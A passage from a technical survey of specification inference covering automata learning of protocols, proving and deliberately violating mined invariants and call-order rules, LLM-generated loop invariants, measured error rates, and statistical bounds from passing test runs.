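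L* and L# need a fixed, finite list of inputs, but real network messages contain keys, counters and other data that change every time. Someone therefore has to write a *mapper*, a program that translates between the learner and the system. When the learner selects `hello`, the mapper builds a valid greeting with the right session data, sends it, and reduces the reply to a symbol such as `ok` or `error`. *Model Learning* (Ali, Sun and Zhao, 2019) describes this abstraction as crucial for realistic systems.

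The choice of symbols limits what behavior the learned machine can capture. If every `hello` the mapper sends is well formed, the learner will never find a bug that malformed ones trigger. Researchers also choose different symbols for the same protocol. In *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) used two collections of models of Bluetooth Low Energy, a protocol for low-power wireless devices. One collection had 7 inputs and the other had 32, with different names, so the researchers had to keep the collections separate.

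Every query must also start from the same state, so the learner resets the system after each one. If a server blocks an address after too many failed logins and the block survives the reset, later queries start from a different state, and the learner records the refusals as effects of the inputs it is trying. Late or lost replies cause similar problems because the standard algorithms assume that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

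Groz and colleagues developed a method for systems that can't be reset. It uses input sequences whose outputs reveal which state the system has reached. According to Vaandrager and colleagues, the method performs competitively with a descendant of L*, but its performance can differ greatly between models of similar size and structure.

### Protocols and industrial components

Network protocols suit these methods well because they have few kinds of messages and strict rules about their order. In 2015, Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll learned state machines from implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. They inspected the machines for unexpected paths and found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's own TLS library. The machines were small enough for a person to read. The 18 reused in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and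 Rot, 2026) have 6 to 16 states and 8 to 11 inputs.

State machines learned from implementations of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, are larger, with 17 to 66 states. Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues learned machines from three SSH servers and used a verification tool to check them against 12 requirements from the official standards. Pellen and colleagues report that every server violated at least one requirement. They also describe a study of five Bluetooth devices in which learning exposed several crashes and a security vulnerability.

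In the SSH study, the intended behavior came from the standards. Queries alone can't show how a system is supposed to behave. If a bug let programs read the file object after closing it, L* would simply learn that `open close read` succeeds.

Old industrial software often has no such standard. Aslam and colleagues applied active learning to 202 software components at ASML, which makes equipment for manufacturing computer chips. Vaandrager and colleagues report that the interface protocols of 134 components were learned within the time limit, and that the main obstacle was checking the proposed state machines. At Philips, Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager learned one state machine from an old power-control component and another from its replacement, then compared the two. The comparison uses the old component as the reference, so it can show that the replacement behaves differently but not which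 of the two is right.

### Speed and accuracy in recent tests

Even small machines can be hard to learn correctly. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues used 596 TLS implementations whose behavior was already known. These implementations had only 22 different state machines, each with 6 to 14 states. Learning every implementation from scratch with L# took about 2.6 million interactions and produced the wrong machine for 75.9% of the implementations. With more thorough tests in place of equivalence queries, learning took 14.3 million interactions, and 32.6% of the learned machines were still wrong. At a tenth of a second per interaction, the 14.3 million interactions would take more than 16 days.

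Their own method, INFERNAL, first checks whether a new implementation matches a machine it already has, and learns a new one only if none fits. When it started with 11 of the 22 machines, it used 3.5 million interactions and got 0.7% of the implementations wrong, compared with 14.2 million and 32.9% for learning from scratch. The method benefits from many implementations sharing a machine, so it would help much less with unrelated systems.

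Learners also use many of their inputs on sequences that produce errors. In many systems most inputs are invalid in most states, and after a fatal error every further input produces another error. On a model of an ASML component with 115 states, L# found 27 states before reaching a limit of one million inputs. Kruger, Junges and Rot changed it to stop each run at the first error, and it found 73. A version given an exact description of which sequences cause errors learned the whole machine with an average of 8,368 inputs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody is likely to have such complete knowledge of ASML's components, so the last figure mainly shows how many inputs are used on errors. Relying on a faulty description is also risky. After the researchers altered four transitions in the description of valid TLS sequences, the two versions that relied on it learned a wrong machine in 56%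 and 100% of runs.

Finding bugs takes far fewer queries than learning a complete machine. In *black-box checking*, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, a verification tool checks every proposed machine, even the early, inaccurate ones, against written requirements. If a machine violates a requirement, the learner runs the sequence that causes the violation on the real system. If the system also violates the requirement, the learner has found a bug. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample that the learner can use to improve the machine without any further search.

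Pellen and colleagues tested black-box checking on 77 models of protocol implementations and industrial controllers. When the full machine could be learned, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the machine first. It saved mostly on the tests that replace equivalence queries, needing only 1.9% of them. On a subset of the models, they also compared it with tests generated from the requirements alone. Black-box checking found every violation in every repetition, using 260 queries on average. The other tests found about 70% of the violations, and only about a quarter of those in every repetition.

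These results come from simulations of models that earlier projects had learned, so they leave out systems that nobody has managed to learn. Even so, some of the models were too large for the learner to finish learning. On 30 programs based on ASML controllers, black-box checking found 94% of the violations of safety requirements. One of the programs has 3,966 states, but the learner's proposed machines, which averaged 29 states, were enough to show that it violates 5 of its 17 requirements. These small machines describe most of the program incorrectly, but the violations are real because the learner reproduced each one on the program itself.

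## Checking an inferred specification by proof and by deliberate violation

A property that held in every recorded run may still fail in the next one. It may also hold without anything in the program depending on it. A proof tool can rule out later failures by reasoning about all possible runs. To learn whether anything depends on the property, researchers break it on purpose and see whether the program still works.

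### Proving Daikon's output

ESC/Java is a checker that reads Java code without running it and warns about possible crashes, such as an array index out of range. It relies on *annotations*, which are preconditions, postconditions and invariants that programmers add to the code as comments. Nimmer and Ernst inserted Daikon's output as annotations and had ESC/Java try to prove each one. They then edited the annotations until ESC/Java could prove all the remaining ones and also prove that the program would not crash.

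The 11 programs had 28 to 1,031 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Three came from a textbook, one came from Java's standard library, and seven were solutions to programming assignments at MIT. Daikon reported 554 invariants, not counting redundant ones, and ESC/Java proved 530 of them (96%). The researchers had to add another 55, so Daikon supplied 530 of the 585 invariants in the finished set (91%).

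StackAr, the stack class from the first section, was one of the complete successes. ESC/Java warned about many possible crashes when the class had no annotations, but with Daikon's 25 invariants added, it proved all 25 and gave no warnings. ESC/Java also proved all 42 of Daikon's invariants for the textbook's queue class, but 13 more were missing, partly because Daikon could not express which slots are unused when the items wrap around the end of the array.

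The researchers measured these rates after improving most of the test suites, so the rates would probably be lower with ordinary unit tests. StackAr's original tests made only 72 calls, and adding 39 lines raised this to about 1,000. Failed proofs often showed what to add. In a class for polynomials, for example, every test of division with a negative coefficient used −1 as the numerator, and Daikon reported this pattern as an invariant. Most of the additions took less than half an hour.

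ESC/Java's proofs also have gaps, so the 96% measures how often two imperfect tools agreed. ESC/Java ignores arithmetic overflow, does not track when different names refer to the same object, and treats every loop as if it ran at most once. It could therefore approve an invariant that first fails on a loop's second pass, and nobody counted how many of the 530 it approved were false. Most of the 24 invariants it failed to prove were true but beyond its abilities.

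Even a sound proof depends on its preconditions. One of the 25 stack invariants is that no item in the stack is null, which the first section described as an accident of the tests. ESC/Java still proved it. ESC/Java checks one method at a time and assumes that callers satisfy each method's precondition, so the proof can succeed only if `push` requires a non-null argument. In a larger program, ESC/Java would check that requirement at every call to `push`, but a class on its own has no callers. ESC/Java also proved that `topAndPop` returns null exactly when the stack is empty, which could mislead a caller who pushes null.

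### Houdini's loop of deletions

Houdini gets its candidates from the program text instead of from runs. Flanagan and Leino (2000), in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, explain that they built it because programmers were reluctant to write annotations. For each field that holds a whole number, Houdini guesses every comparison (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >) with −1, 0, 1 and the number fields declared earlier in the class. For each reference to an object, it guesses that the reference is never null. It then runs this loop:

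```
insert every candidate into the program
repeat:
    run ESC/Java
    delete each candidate that ESC/Java cannot prove
until ESC/Java can prove all that remain
```

Houdini must run ESC/Java repeatedly, because ESC/Java may use a false candidate to prove another. Suppose method A passes its argument to B, B passes it to C, and Houdini generates for each method the candidate precondition that the argument is not null. If the program somewhere calls A with null, the first round deletes only A's precondition, because ESC/Java still assumed that precondition when checking the call to B. The second round deletes B's precondition and the third deletes C's. The loop must end, because every round except the last removes at least one candidate.

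The surviving annotations may depend on one another circularly. For example, Houdini guesses that each method is never called. If two methods are called only by each other, each guess depends on the other, and both survive. Both guesses are also true, because neither method can run until the other calls it. The same reasoning covers the other annotations. They all hold when the program starts, so if any ever failed, there would be a first failure. Every annotation would hold just before it, and ESC/Java has already checked that no step from such a state can break one.

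Houdini also finds the largest set of candidates that can be proved together. No member of a provable set can be removed first, because the others are still there to support its proof, so Houdini keeps the whole set.

On a commercial program of 36,000 lines, Houdini made 25,703 guesses and kept 31% of them, including trivial ones, such as that an array's length is at least −1. ESC/Java's warnings fell from 3,615 to 774. Part of the drop came from optimistic assumptions about libraries whose code Houdini did not check, for instance that their methods never return null. A wrong assumption of this kind can hide a real crash. With pessimistic assumptions, 2,037 warnings remained. Inspecting 100 warnings took nine hours and turned up three real errors.

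Houdini's loop cannot add an invariant that is missing from its candidates, and it never joins candidates with "or". Nimmer and Ernst point out that a single missing invariant also makes Houdini delete every other invariant that depends on it. They suggest using Daikon's richer output as the starting set of candidates.

Running a program before trying to prove candidates also saves time. Houdini needed 62 hours for the commercial program, so Flanagan and Leino built a prototype that first ran the program and recorded which candidates failed, so that ESC/Java had fewer to check. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a system that does the same for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The system tests candidates on random inputs, using a Python version of the program, before anyone attempts a proof.

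### Loop invariants proposed by language models

Unlike ESC/Java, a full verifier has to account for every pass through a loop, which requires a loop invariant. In an example from Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, a program starts with x = 0 and y = 100. As long as y is positive, it adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. The task is to prove that x > y at the end. The invariant 5x + 3y = 300 is enough, because it meets three conditions:

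1. It is true at the start, since 5 × 0 + 3 × 100 = 300.
2. Each pass preserves it, by adding 15 to 5x and subtracting 15 from 3y.
3. It implies the goal when the loop ends. At that point y ≤ 0, so 5x ≥ 300, and x is at least 60.

An automatic solver can check all three conditions. A wrong proposal from a language model therefore costs time but can't produce a false proof.

This combination now nearly always succeeds on short programs with one loop. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested it on 460 C programs with GPT-4.1. Their tool solved 445 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 93.1% of all attempts succeeded.

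Models often get the main idea right but miss a detail. In one of these programs, j counts from 1 to m while a goes up or down by one on each pass, and the task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but omitted that j is at most m + 1. Without that limit, the verifier can establish only that j > m when the loop ends, so the bounds on a are too loose to prove the result. The tool prompted the model to explain its proof, translated the explanation into small logical steps and used a solver to check each one. The step from "j > m" to "j = m + 1" failed. After a prompt identified this error, the model added the missing limit.

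Less specific feedback has worked poorly. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, tested GPT-4o and Mistral Large on 210 problems that earlier work had shown to be solvable. The models found an invariant for up to 78% of the problems, but they repaired at most 16% of their failed invariants when the prompt gave only the failed condition or the variable values that violated it.

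An invariant can also be built by adding facts, rather than by deleting candidates as Houdini does. In *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model suggests simple conditions and a search procedure combines them into small facts. The solver accepts a fact if it is true when the loop starts and each pass preserves it, assuming that the facts already accepted also hold. LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic. Some results go beyond single loops. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports correct invariants for all 110 of its Dafny programs, which include arrays and nested loops. In *AxDafny* (2026), the verifier accepted 725 of 782 Dafny programs (92.7%) with annotations from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

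C code that manipulates memory is much harder. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) had three models write specifications and proof annotations for 303 functions. The verifier accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results, but only about 12% of those for functions with loops or concurrency.

A provable invariant may still not help prove the property of interest. For example, knowing that x > 0 does not help prove that x never equals 700, but knowing that x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 is enough. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5.2 with UAutomizer, a leading verifier that finds invariants without a language model. On 866 C programs, averaging 52 lines, the verifier confirmed the model's invariant for 710. Yet with a limit of 60 seconds, the model's invariants made it possible to solve only 21 programs that UAutomizer could not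 solve alone, and with 500 seconds only one. In a sample of 50 cases where the verifier ran out of time, 19 of the proposed invariants merely repeated the property to be proved.

Pinto and colleagues found a similar gap on 123 harder problems from the same source, where 72.4% of GPT-5.2's invariants were correct but only 37.1% made verification faster. Those that helped gave an average speedup of more than tenfold, so running the model alongside an ordinary verifier can still be worthwhile.

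### Breaking a rule on purpose

A program may always make two calls in the same order just because someone wrote them that way. *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012) tests whether the order matters by changing it and rerunning the program's tests. In one program, `setArchive` always came before `setSymbolicLink`, but every test still passed with the calls reversed. In a library that generates Java bytecode, `loadThis` always came before `invokeConstructor`. Reversing those two caused no immediate crash, but the library produced invalid bytecode and a test failed much later.

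Swapping lines of source code is rarely possible, because the two calls may be in different methods. Gabel and Su instead use *lazy evaluation*, which means postponing a computation until later. Their tool packages the first call with its arguments, lets the program continue, and runs the package after the second call:

```
Original program          Rewritten program
loadThis()                save loadThis() for later
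...                       ...
invokeConstructor()       invokeConstructor()
                          run the saved loadThis()
```

The tool uses a trace of the original program to find the shortest delay that breaks the rule, so that it disturbs everything else as little as possible. If the program needs the postponed call's return value, the tool substitutes a nearby variable of the right type or a default value.

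The researchers ran a rule miner on ten widely used Java programs with its usual filters turned off, so that it reported every pair of calls that seemed to follow a fixed order. They then tried to break each of the 7,848 rules:

| What happened | Rules | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 | Probably not a real rule |
| The program crashed before the second call | 1,845 | Probably not a real rule |
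| Both calls ran in the wrong order and all tests passed | 4,303 | Probably not a real rule |
| The second call crashed | 154 | Probably real |
| The first call crashed when it finally ran | 107 | Probably real |
| Both calls ran, but a test failed later | 476 | Probably real |

Many of the 963 unbreakable rules concern a method that calls another, so no programmer could reverse the order of the two calls either. Perracotta, which mines alternating events, needed a special filter to remove such pairs, but this approach excludes them without one.

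The 1,845 early crashes are harder to interpret, because the program never reached the forbidden order. Suppose a, b and c run in sequence and b needs a. Postponing a until after c makes b crash, but that isn't evidence that a must come before c. In other cases the program checks for the mistake and stops, so the rule may well be real. Gabel and Su concede that this is their weakest category, so the count of 737 real rules could be too low.

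The most valuable rules are probably the 476 whose violation went unnoticed until a later test, since a programmer who breaks one gets no warning at the time. In the search library Lucene, postponing a commit until after the index closes silently corrupts the index. In the database H2, reading a connection's password hash before initialization finishes returns a wrong value.

### How tests mislead the method

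A weak test suite makes real rules look unnecessary. If no test had opened the corrupted Lucene index, the tool would have discarded the rule about committing first. The tool checks beforehand that the tests exercise both calls, but it doesn't check that they would detect the damage.

Gabel and Su examined a random sample of 25 of the 4,303 rules they had rejected because all tests passed, and judged every rejection correct. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 11% of the rejections were wrong, or more than 470 rules, a sample of 25 would still contain no wrong rejections about one time in twenty. The method could therefore be missing a large share of the real rules even though most of its rejections are right.

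The tool can also accept a false rule, because postponing a call may change more than the order. The call might run without a lock it needs, even though the tool tries to reacquire it, or the substituted return value might make the program fail. Narrow usage also makes the tool accept rules that may hold for the tested program but are false in general. If every list in a program might be empty, getting an element without first checking the list's size will make tests fail, so the tool will treat the check as necessary for all lists.

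The experiments took two weeks of processor time. Most rules took less than two minutes each, probably less than a person would need to investigate one.

### Obeyed, needed or intended

It would be easy to prove that `setArchive` always comes before `setSymbolicLink`, because the calls are on consecutive lines. The proof would show that the code obeys the rule, but the experiment shows that, as far as the tests can detect, the program works correctly without obeying it. Conversely, if a program breaks an important rule on one rare path, a proof tool will reject the rule even though the bug is in that path. Breaking the rule on the ordinary paths might still make tests fail and reveal that the rule matters.

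A proof covers only what is in the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which examines code that language models write together with proofs, treats a verifier's approval as the weakest of three checks. A method with no postcondition can pass because there is almost nothing to prove. The next check is whether at least one postcondition refers to a separate specification, but that specification may still not be what anyone wanted.

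As noted in the first section, a proof tool could confirm the unintended postcondition that the stack's `makeEmpty` method leaves the array unchanged. Someone could test this postcondition by violating it, changing the method so that it clears the array. Tests that only push and pop items would still pass, correctly suggesting that nothing depends on the old items left in the array. But the default tests in Gabel and Su's tool compare a program's output with the original version's output. If the program printed the whole array, clearing it would change the output, and the tool would report that the leftover items are necessary.

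## How often inferred specifications are right

Published error rates for inferred specifications range from 3% to 99.5%, partly because some tools are more accurate than others and partly because researchers have used different standards of correctness and counted different things.

### Daikon's contracts and programmers' own

Programmers who use the language Eiffel routinely write *contracts*, which are preconditions, postconditions and class invariants that the program can check as it runs. This makes it possible to compare inferred specifications with written ones. Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 Eiffel classes, some from widely used libraries and some by students. Daikon inferred more than 19,500 clauses, which they compared with the contracts already in the code.

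Daikon found about 60% of the clauses the programmers had written, and it produced about five times as many relevant clauses as they did. About a third of its output was incorrect or irrelevant.

In the Eiffel study, inferred preconditions and postconditions were more often irrelevant than incorrect. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) reports that with a medium-sized test suite, 83% to 92% were correct but only 54% to 67% were relevant. With large test suites, an average of 90% were correct, though the figure ranged from 40% to 100%.

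Daikon found about 60% of the clauses that programmers had written. Those contracts were partial and occasionally wrong, so this recall figure doesn't measure how much of a complete specification Daikon would find. For every 100 clauses that programmers wrote, Daikon produced about 500 relevant ones. Meyer (2017) looks back on the study in *Fourteen years of software engineering at ETH Zurich* and calls the written and inferred contracts "largely disjoint". This is partly right, because most of the inferred clauses were new, but Daikon also found most of the written ones.

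The Eiffel programs had at most 1,500 lines each. Hellendoorn and colleagues studied seven large C# projects. They ran Daikon on each project's full test suite, picked five methods at random from each project, and had two experienced programmers judge every inferred precondition and postcondition. Of almost 500 invariants, 31.7% were valid, 42.6% were invalid and 25.7% were irrelevant to the method. Preconditions were invalid more often than postconditions (50.2% versus 36.8%).

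These figures somewhat overstate how well Daikon did. The raters called a relevant invariant invalid only if they had convincing evidence against it. They considered about 17% of the valid invariants useless, mostly because those invariants stated that a method leaves unchanged something it obviously doesn't touch. The researchers had already removed invariants about system constants, which made up more than a fifth of the original output.

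One of the methods, `Increment`, adds a number to a counter. Daikon inferred the precondition that the counter is zero. The test suite called the method many times, but never twice on the same counter.

### Asking people to remove the mistakes

A high error rate would matter less if people could easily spot the false invariants. Nimmer and Ernst had 33 participants use Daikon's output with the checker ESC/Java, and concluded that removing incorrect invariants was usually easy. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people could do this without a checker.

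The 30 participants were students at two South Korean universities, 11 graduate and 19 undergraduate. Each student received a printout of one Java class with 84 to 127 of Daikon's invariants and marked each invariant as correct or incorrect. The three classes were StackAr (the stack from the first section), a matrix class and a polynomial class. The researchers told the students to assume the code was correct, so they didn't have to guess what the programmer had intended. The researchers also left out preconditions, since a tester can't know which inputs a method is meant to accept.

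To get the right answers, the researchers tried to break each invariant with 100,000 random tests and then with a separate random tester that ran for 24 hours. Three of them examined whatever survived. The table shows the students' average error rates:

| Class | Group | Correct invariants rejected | Incorrect invariants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackAr | Graduates | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| StackAr | Undergraduates | 25.5% | 58.6% |
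| Matrix | Graduates | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Matrix | Undergraduates | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Polynomial | Graduates | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| Polynomial | Undergraduates | 31.7% | 45.3% |

The undergraduates' list for StackAr starts with 55 correct invariants and 30 incorrect ones. An average student keeps about 41 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones, so review lowers the share of incorrect invariants only from 35% to 30% and removes about 14 correct ones. Review helped more with the graduates' matrix class, where the same calculation shows a drop from 18% to about 7%.

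Staats and colleagues expected people to accept false invariants, because finding a counterexample takes effort, but did not expect them to reject so many true ones. Neither program complexity nor the students' grades or experience explained how well they did. The students worked on paper with unfamiliar code for at most an hour, so the code's own developers might do much better. However, the classes they examined were small, and StackAr is about as easy to understand as real code gets.

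### False alarms from rules about calls

Researchers can also judge a rule by the alarms it raises in other people's programs. *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) did this with 200 open-source Java projects, using 182 rules that other researchers had written by hand from Java's documentation and 17 that others had mined from large traces. While each project's tests ran, a monitoring tool reported any sequence of calls on the relevant objects that broke a rule.

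The researchers inspected 652 violations of the hand-written rules and a random sample of 200 violations of the mined ones. They could not classify 22 of these. Of the rest, 530 of the 640 violations of hand-written rules (82.81%) and 186 of the 190 violations of mined rules (97.89%) were false alarms.

The remaining 114 violations came from 97 different bugs. Two had already been fixed, and the researchers reported the other 95. Developers accepted 76 of the reports and rejected three, according to *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a longer account of the work by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues. This is a good result for monitoring, but it is little evidence that mined rules find bugs, because all but four of the 114 violations involved hand-written rules. The researchers also used only 17 mined rules from a collection of 223, leaving out the rest because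 of problems with them.

The false alarms from hand-written rules are more surprising, since those rules came from the official documentation. The share of false alarms varied widely between rules. One rule requires a program to hold a lock while it goes through a shared collection, and 19 of its 22 alarms were bugs. The `hasNext` rule, often the standard example in papers on specification mining, requires a program to check that items are left by calling `hasNext` before it calls `next` to get one. Only four of its 157 alarms were bugs. A program that has just checked that a list isn't empty can safely take the first item without calling `hasNext`.

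Three years later, the researchers repeated the experiment on 18 larger and better-maintained projects, using only hand-written rules. They inspected all 742 violations and classified 85.95% as false alarms. Developers were less receptive than in the first experiment. Of 75 reported bugs, they had accepted 13, rejected 16, and not yet decided on the other 46. If the rejected reports also count as false alarms, the false alarm rate was higher than 85.95%.

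### Weighting the evidence by code quality

Most specification miners treat all code as equally good evidence. In *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012), Le Goues and Weimer argued that this is a major reason for the miners' high error rates. They mined rules of the form "a must be followed by b" from the possible paths through source code, rather than from recorded runs.

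The simplest miner of this kind counts how often a call to b follows a call to a and how often it doesn't, then ranks the pairs. On a million lines of Java, it proposed 2,808 rules, of which 13 were real, a false positive rate of 99.5%. Weimer had already helped develop a better miner, which requires both calls to come from the same library and looks for rules that programs follow on some normal path but break on some error-handling path, where programmers often make mistakes. It proposed 649 rules for the same code, of which 69 were real, a false positive rate of 89%.

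Le Goues and Weimer added measures of code quality, including how recently programmers had changed the code, how readable it was and how likely each path was to run. In Ptolemy, a Java program for design modeling, counting alone ranks a real rule, that `getReadAccess` must be followed by `doneReading`, close to a coincidence, that `isConstant` is followed by `isEvaluated`. The predicted chance that a path will run helps tell them apart. It averages 39% for paths that follow the real rule and only 4% for paths that break it, so the violations are probably mistakes in neglected code. For the coincidence the pattern is reversed, with 31% for paths that follow it and 58% for paths that break it.

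With these measures, the false positive rate fell to 63%, and the rules found 884 violations, compared with 663 for the earlier miner. A stricter setting produced one false rule, a rate of 3%, but its rules found only 355 violations. A user who wants to find bugs might reasonably prefer the first setting, even though most of its rules are wrong.

The method still infers what programmers intended from what they usually do, but it gives more weight to code by careful programmers. It can't correct for mistakes in good code, such as the one in StackAr's `makeEmpty`.

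### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts these measurements beside three from earlier sections:

| Study | Programs and evidence | What the study counted | What "wrong" means | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmer and Ernst | 11 Java programs of up to 1,031 lines, most with improved tests | Invariants | ESC/Java could not prove it | 4% |
| Polikarpova and colleagues | 25 Eiffel classes, large test suites | Contract clauses | Incorrect | 10% on average |
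| Staats and colleagues | 3 small Java classes, 1,000 random tests each | Postconditions and class invariants | A test or a researcher found a counterexample | 17% to 35% |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | 7 large C# projects, their own tests | Preconditions and postconditions | Raters found it invalid, or invalid or irrelevant | 43%, or 68% |
| Arvan and colleagues | Large Java projects, their own tests | Invariants | It does not follow from the code's logic and stated intent | 18% for Oca, 76% for Daikon |
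| Gabel and Su | 10 Java programs, their own tests | Rules about the order of two calls | Breaking the order caused no test failure, or the tool could not test it | 91% |
| Le Goues and Weimer | Over a million lines of source code, no runs | Rules about the order of two calls | Programs may break it without error | 99.5%, 89%, 63% and 3%, by method |
| Legunsen and colleagues | 200 Java projects, written and generated tests | Inspected violations | The violation is not a bug | 83% for hand-written rules, 98% for mined rules |

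The measured error rate can depend entirely on what counts as wrong. *claimcheck* (2026) uses a benchmark of 62 textbook programs in Dafny, each with a description in words and a formal contract. The benchmark also has 182 versions deliberately damaged by changing the description, the contract, or both the contract and the code. Dafny's verifier accepts all 182. Their error rate is zero if a contract only has to be provable, and 100% if it must also match the description.

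Invariants and rules about calls are also judged by different standards. An invariant is wrong if some run breaks it, but Le Goues and Weimer count a rule as wrong if a program could break it without making a mistake, even if no program ever does. All the rules that Gabel and Su tested had held in the recorded runs, so a researcher who only looked for counterexamples in those runs would have judged them correct.

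Two of the studies ran Daikon on the same 50-line class, StackAr, and their results show the effect of the tests. ESC/Java proved all 25 of the invariants that Daikon inferred from Nimmer and Ernst's tests. Daikon inferred 85 invariants from the 1,000 random tests of Staats and colleagues, and 30 of them (35%) were false. But the studies differed in more than their tests. Nimmer and Ernst did not count redundant invariants, and ESC/Java could assume that callers respect the inferred preconditions, which Staats and colleagues removed.

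Tests may also cover only small inputs. The evolutionary search tool in *EvoSpex* (2021) inferred postconditions from objects of limited size. When the researchers allowed larger objects, postconditions failed in two of nine cases (4 of 30 in one and 5 of 33 in the other).

Hellendoorn and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and those of the Eiffel study mainly to program size. This is plausible, because a method in a large system depends on objects from all over the program, and its tests cover few of those objects' possible states. But the two studies also differed in language, tests and raters, so size may explain less of the gap than it seems to. The kind of property matters too. Nearly all the valid C# invariants were simple, such as that an object is not null, and the raters rejected every invariant that limited a variable to a short list of observed values.

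Finally, the rates have different denominators, such as the number of rules or the number of alarms. Suppose a miner reports 100 rules and 90 are correct. Programmers mostly follow correct rules, so perhaps nine of the 90 are broken, once each, which gives nine real bugs. If each of the ten false rules raises 50 alarms, there are 500 false alarms, so 98% of the alarms are false even though 90% of the rules are correct.

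Duplicate violations also affect the false-alarm rate. In the study of 200 projects, 40 of the 110 real violations of hand-written rules were in one library, Joda-Time, mostly because 33 unit tests repeated the same faulty pattern. Legunsen and colleagues note that if the tests had shared one method for this step, the library would have had only four violations. With the same number of false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate would then have been 88% instead of 83%.

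### What passing runs can establish

None of these studies gives the probability that a particular inferred property is true. A simple calculation shows how much evidence a set of passing runs provides for it.

It reverses Angluin's reasoning about random tests. She fixed the tolerable error and worked out the number of tests. Here the number of passing runs, n, is known, and the unknown is p, the share of inputs on which the property fails. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n independent runs would all pass only 5% of the time:

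(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from about 2.996. After 1,000 passing runs, we can be 95% confident that the property fails on less than 0.3% of inputs. After ten runs, the exact bound is 26%, and the approximation gives 30%.

The bound limits how often the property fails but doesn't show that it always holds. A property that fails on one input in 10,000 still has a 90% chance of holding in all of 1,000 runs. The bound may be good enough for a monitor that logs odd behavior, but not for a proof or for a program that an attacker can send any input to.

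The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests call `Increment` only on new counters, the bound covers only calls on new counters, no matter how many calls the tests make. The inferred precondition fails on the second call to any counter that the first call changed. Most test suites aren't random samples, because programmers choose the cases. A well-chosen edge case may be more useful than a thousand random inputs, but the formula doesn't apply to cases chosen by hand.

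Repeated samples from one run don't count as independent, and they misled Daikon in the array-summing program. It is safer to count only the whole runs that reach the program point.

A detector that tests many candidates also needs a looser bound. With m candidates fixed in advance, the probability that at least one with a failure rate of p or more survives n runs is at most m(1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a bound for all the survivors together:

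p ≈ (ln m + 3)/n.

Daikon created about 5.5 million candidate properties for the aircraft program `tcas`. After 1,000 independent runs, the bound for all the surviving candidates together would be about 1.9%, compared with 0.3% for a single property chosen beforehand. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so six times as many runs would bring it back to 0.3%.

The same idea can help decide when to stop collecting traces. *Have We Seen Enough Traces?* (2015), by Hila Cohen and Shahar Maoz, gives a statistical method for estimating whether a set of traces is complete enough for a particular miner, such as k-tails. A cruder test needs only the formula above. The user learns a state machine from one batch of traces, then collects 300 more. If the machine accepts all 300, we can be 95% confident that it would reject less than 1% of future traces from the same source.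 If it rejects one, the user can add that trace, learn a new machine and start again with fresh traces. Later attempts need more traces, as in Angluin's scheme.

A miner can pass this test and still be wrong if the source of the traces never produces the cases that would expose the error. Hellendoorn and colleagues found this problem when building a large set of labelled invariants. They ran 100 random samples of a project's tests, each a tenth of the total, and labelled an invariant valid only if every sample that reached the method supported it. Among the simple kinds of invariant they used, this procedure still labelled as valid nearly 30% of those that human raters had called invalid. All the samples came from the same test suite, so none could include a case that the suite lacked.

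The researchers then trained a neural network on these imperfect labels to score an invariant's validity using the method's code. Given one valid and one invalid invariant from the hand-labelled set, it scored the valid one higher 83% of the time. A version given only the invariant did so 61% of the time. In one method, Daikon had inferred that a data stream is never null on entry, but the method's first line checks whether the stream is null, which would be pointless if it never were. The version without the code ranked this invariant among the most credible 20%, while the full network ranked it in the bottom half.

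## Rules inferred from neuron activations

Daikon works on variables that programmers chose and named, whereas a neural network has only activations, often thousands in each layer, with no assigned meanings. Researchers can still record them and look for conditions that always accompany a particular output. An *activation rule* states that such a condition, at one layer, implies a property of the output.

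Prophecy, which the first section mentioned, is the closest counterpart to Daikon for neural networks. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method, and Gopinath and colleagues turned it into an automated tool in 2025. Its rules have this form:

for every input x, σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x)).

Here F_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l, F(x) is the output, σ is the condition and P is the output property. Daikon infers both preconditions and postconditions, while Prophecy infers only σ and takes P from the user.

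### Reading rules from a decision tree

The 2019 paper illustrates the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x and y, and chooses the class with the higher score:

```
A = max(0, x − y)               B = max(0, x + y)
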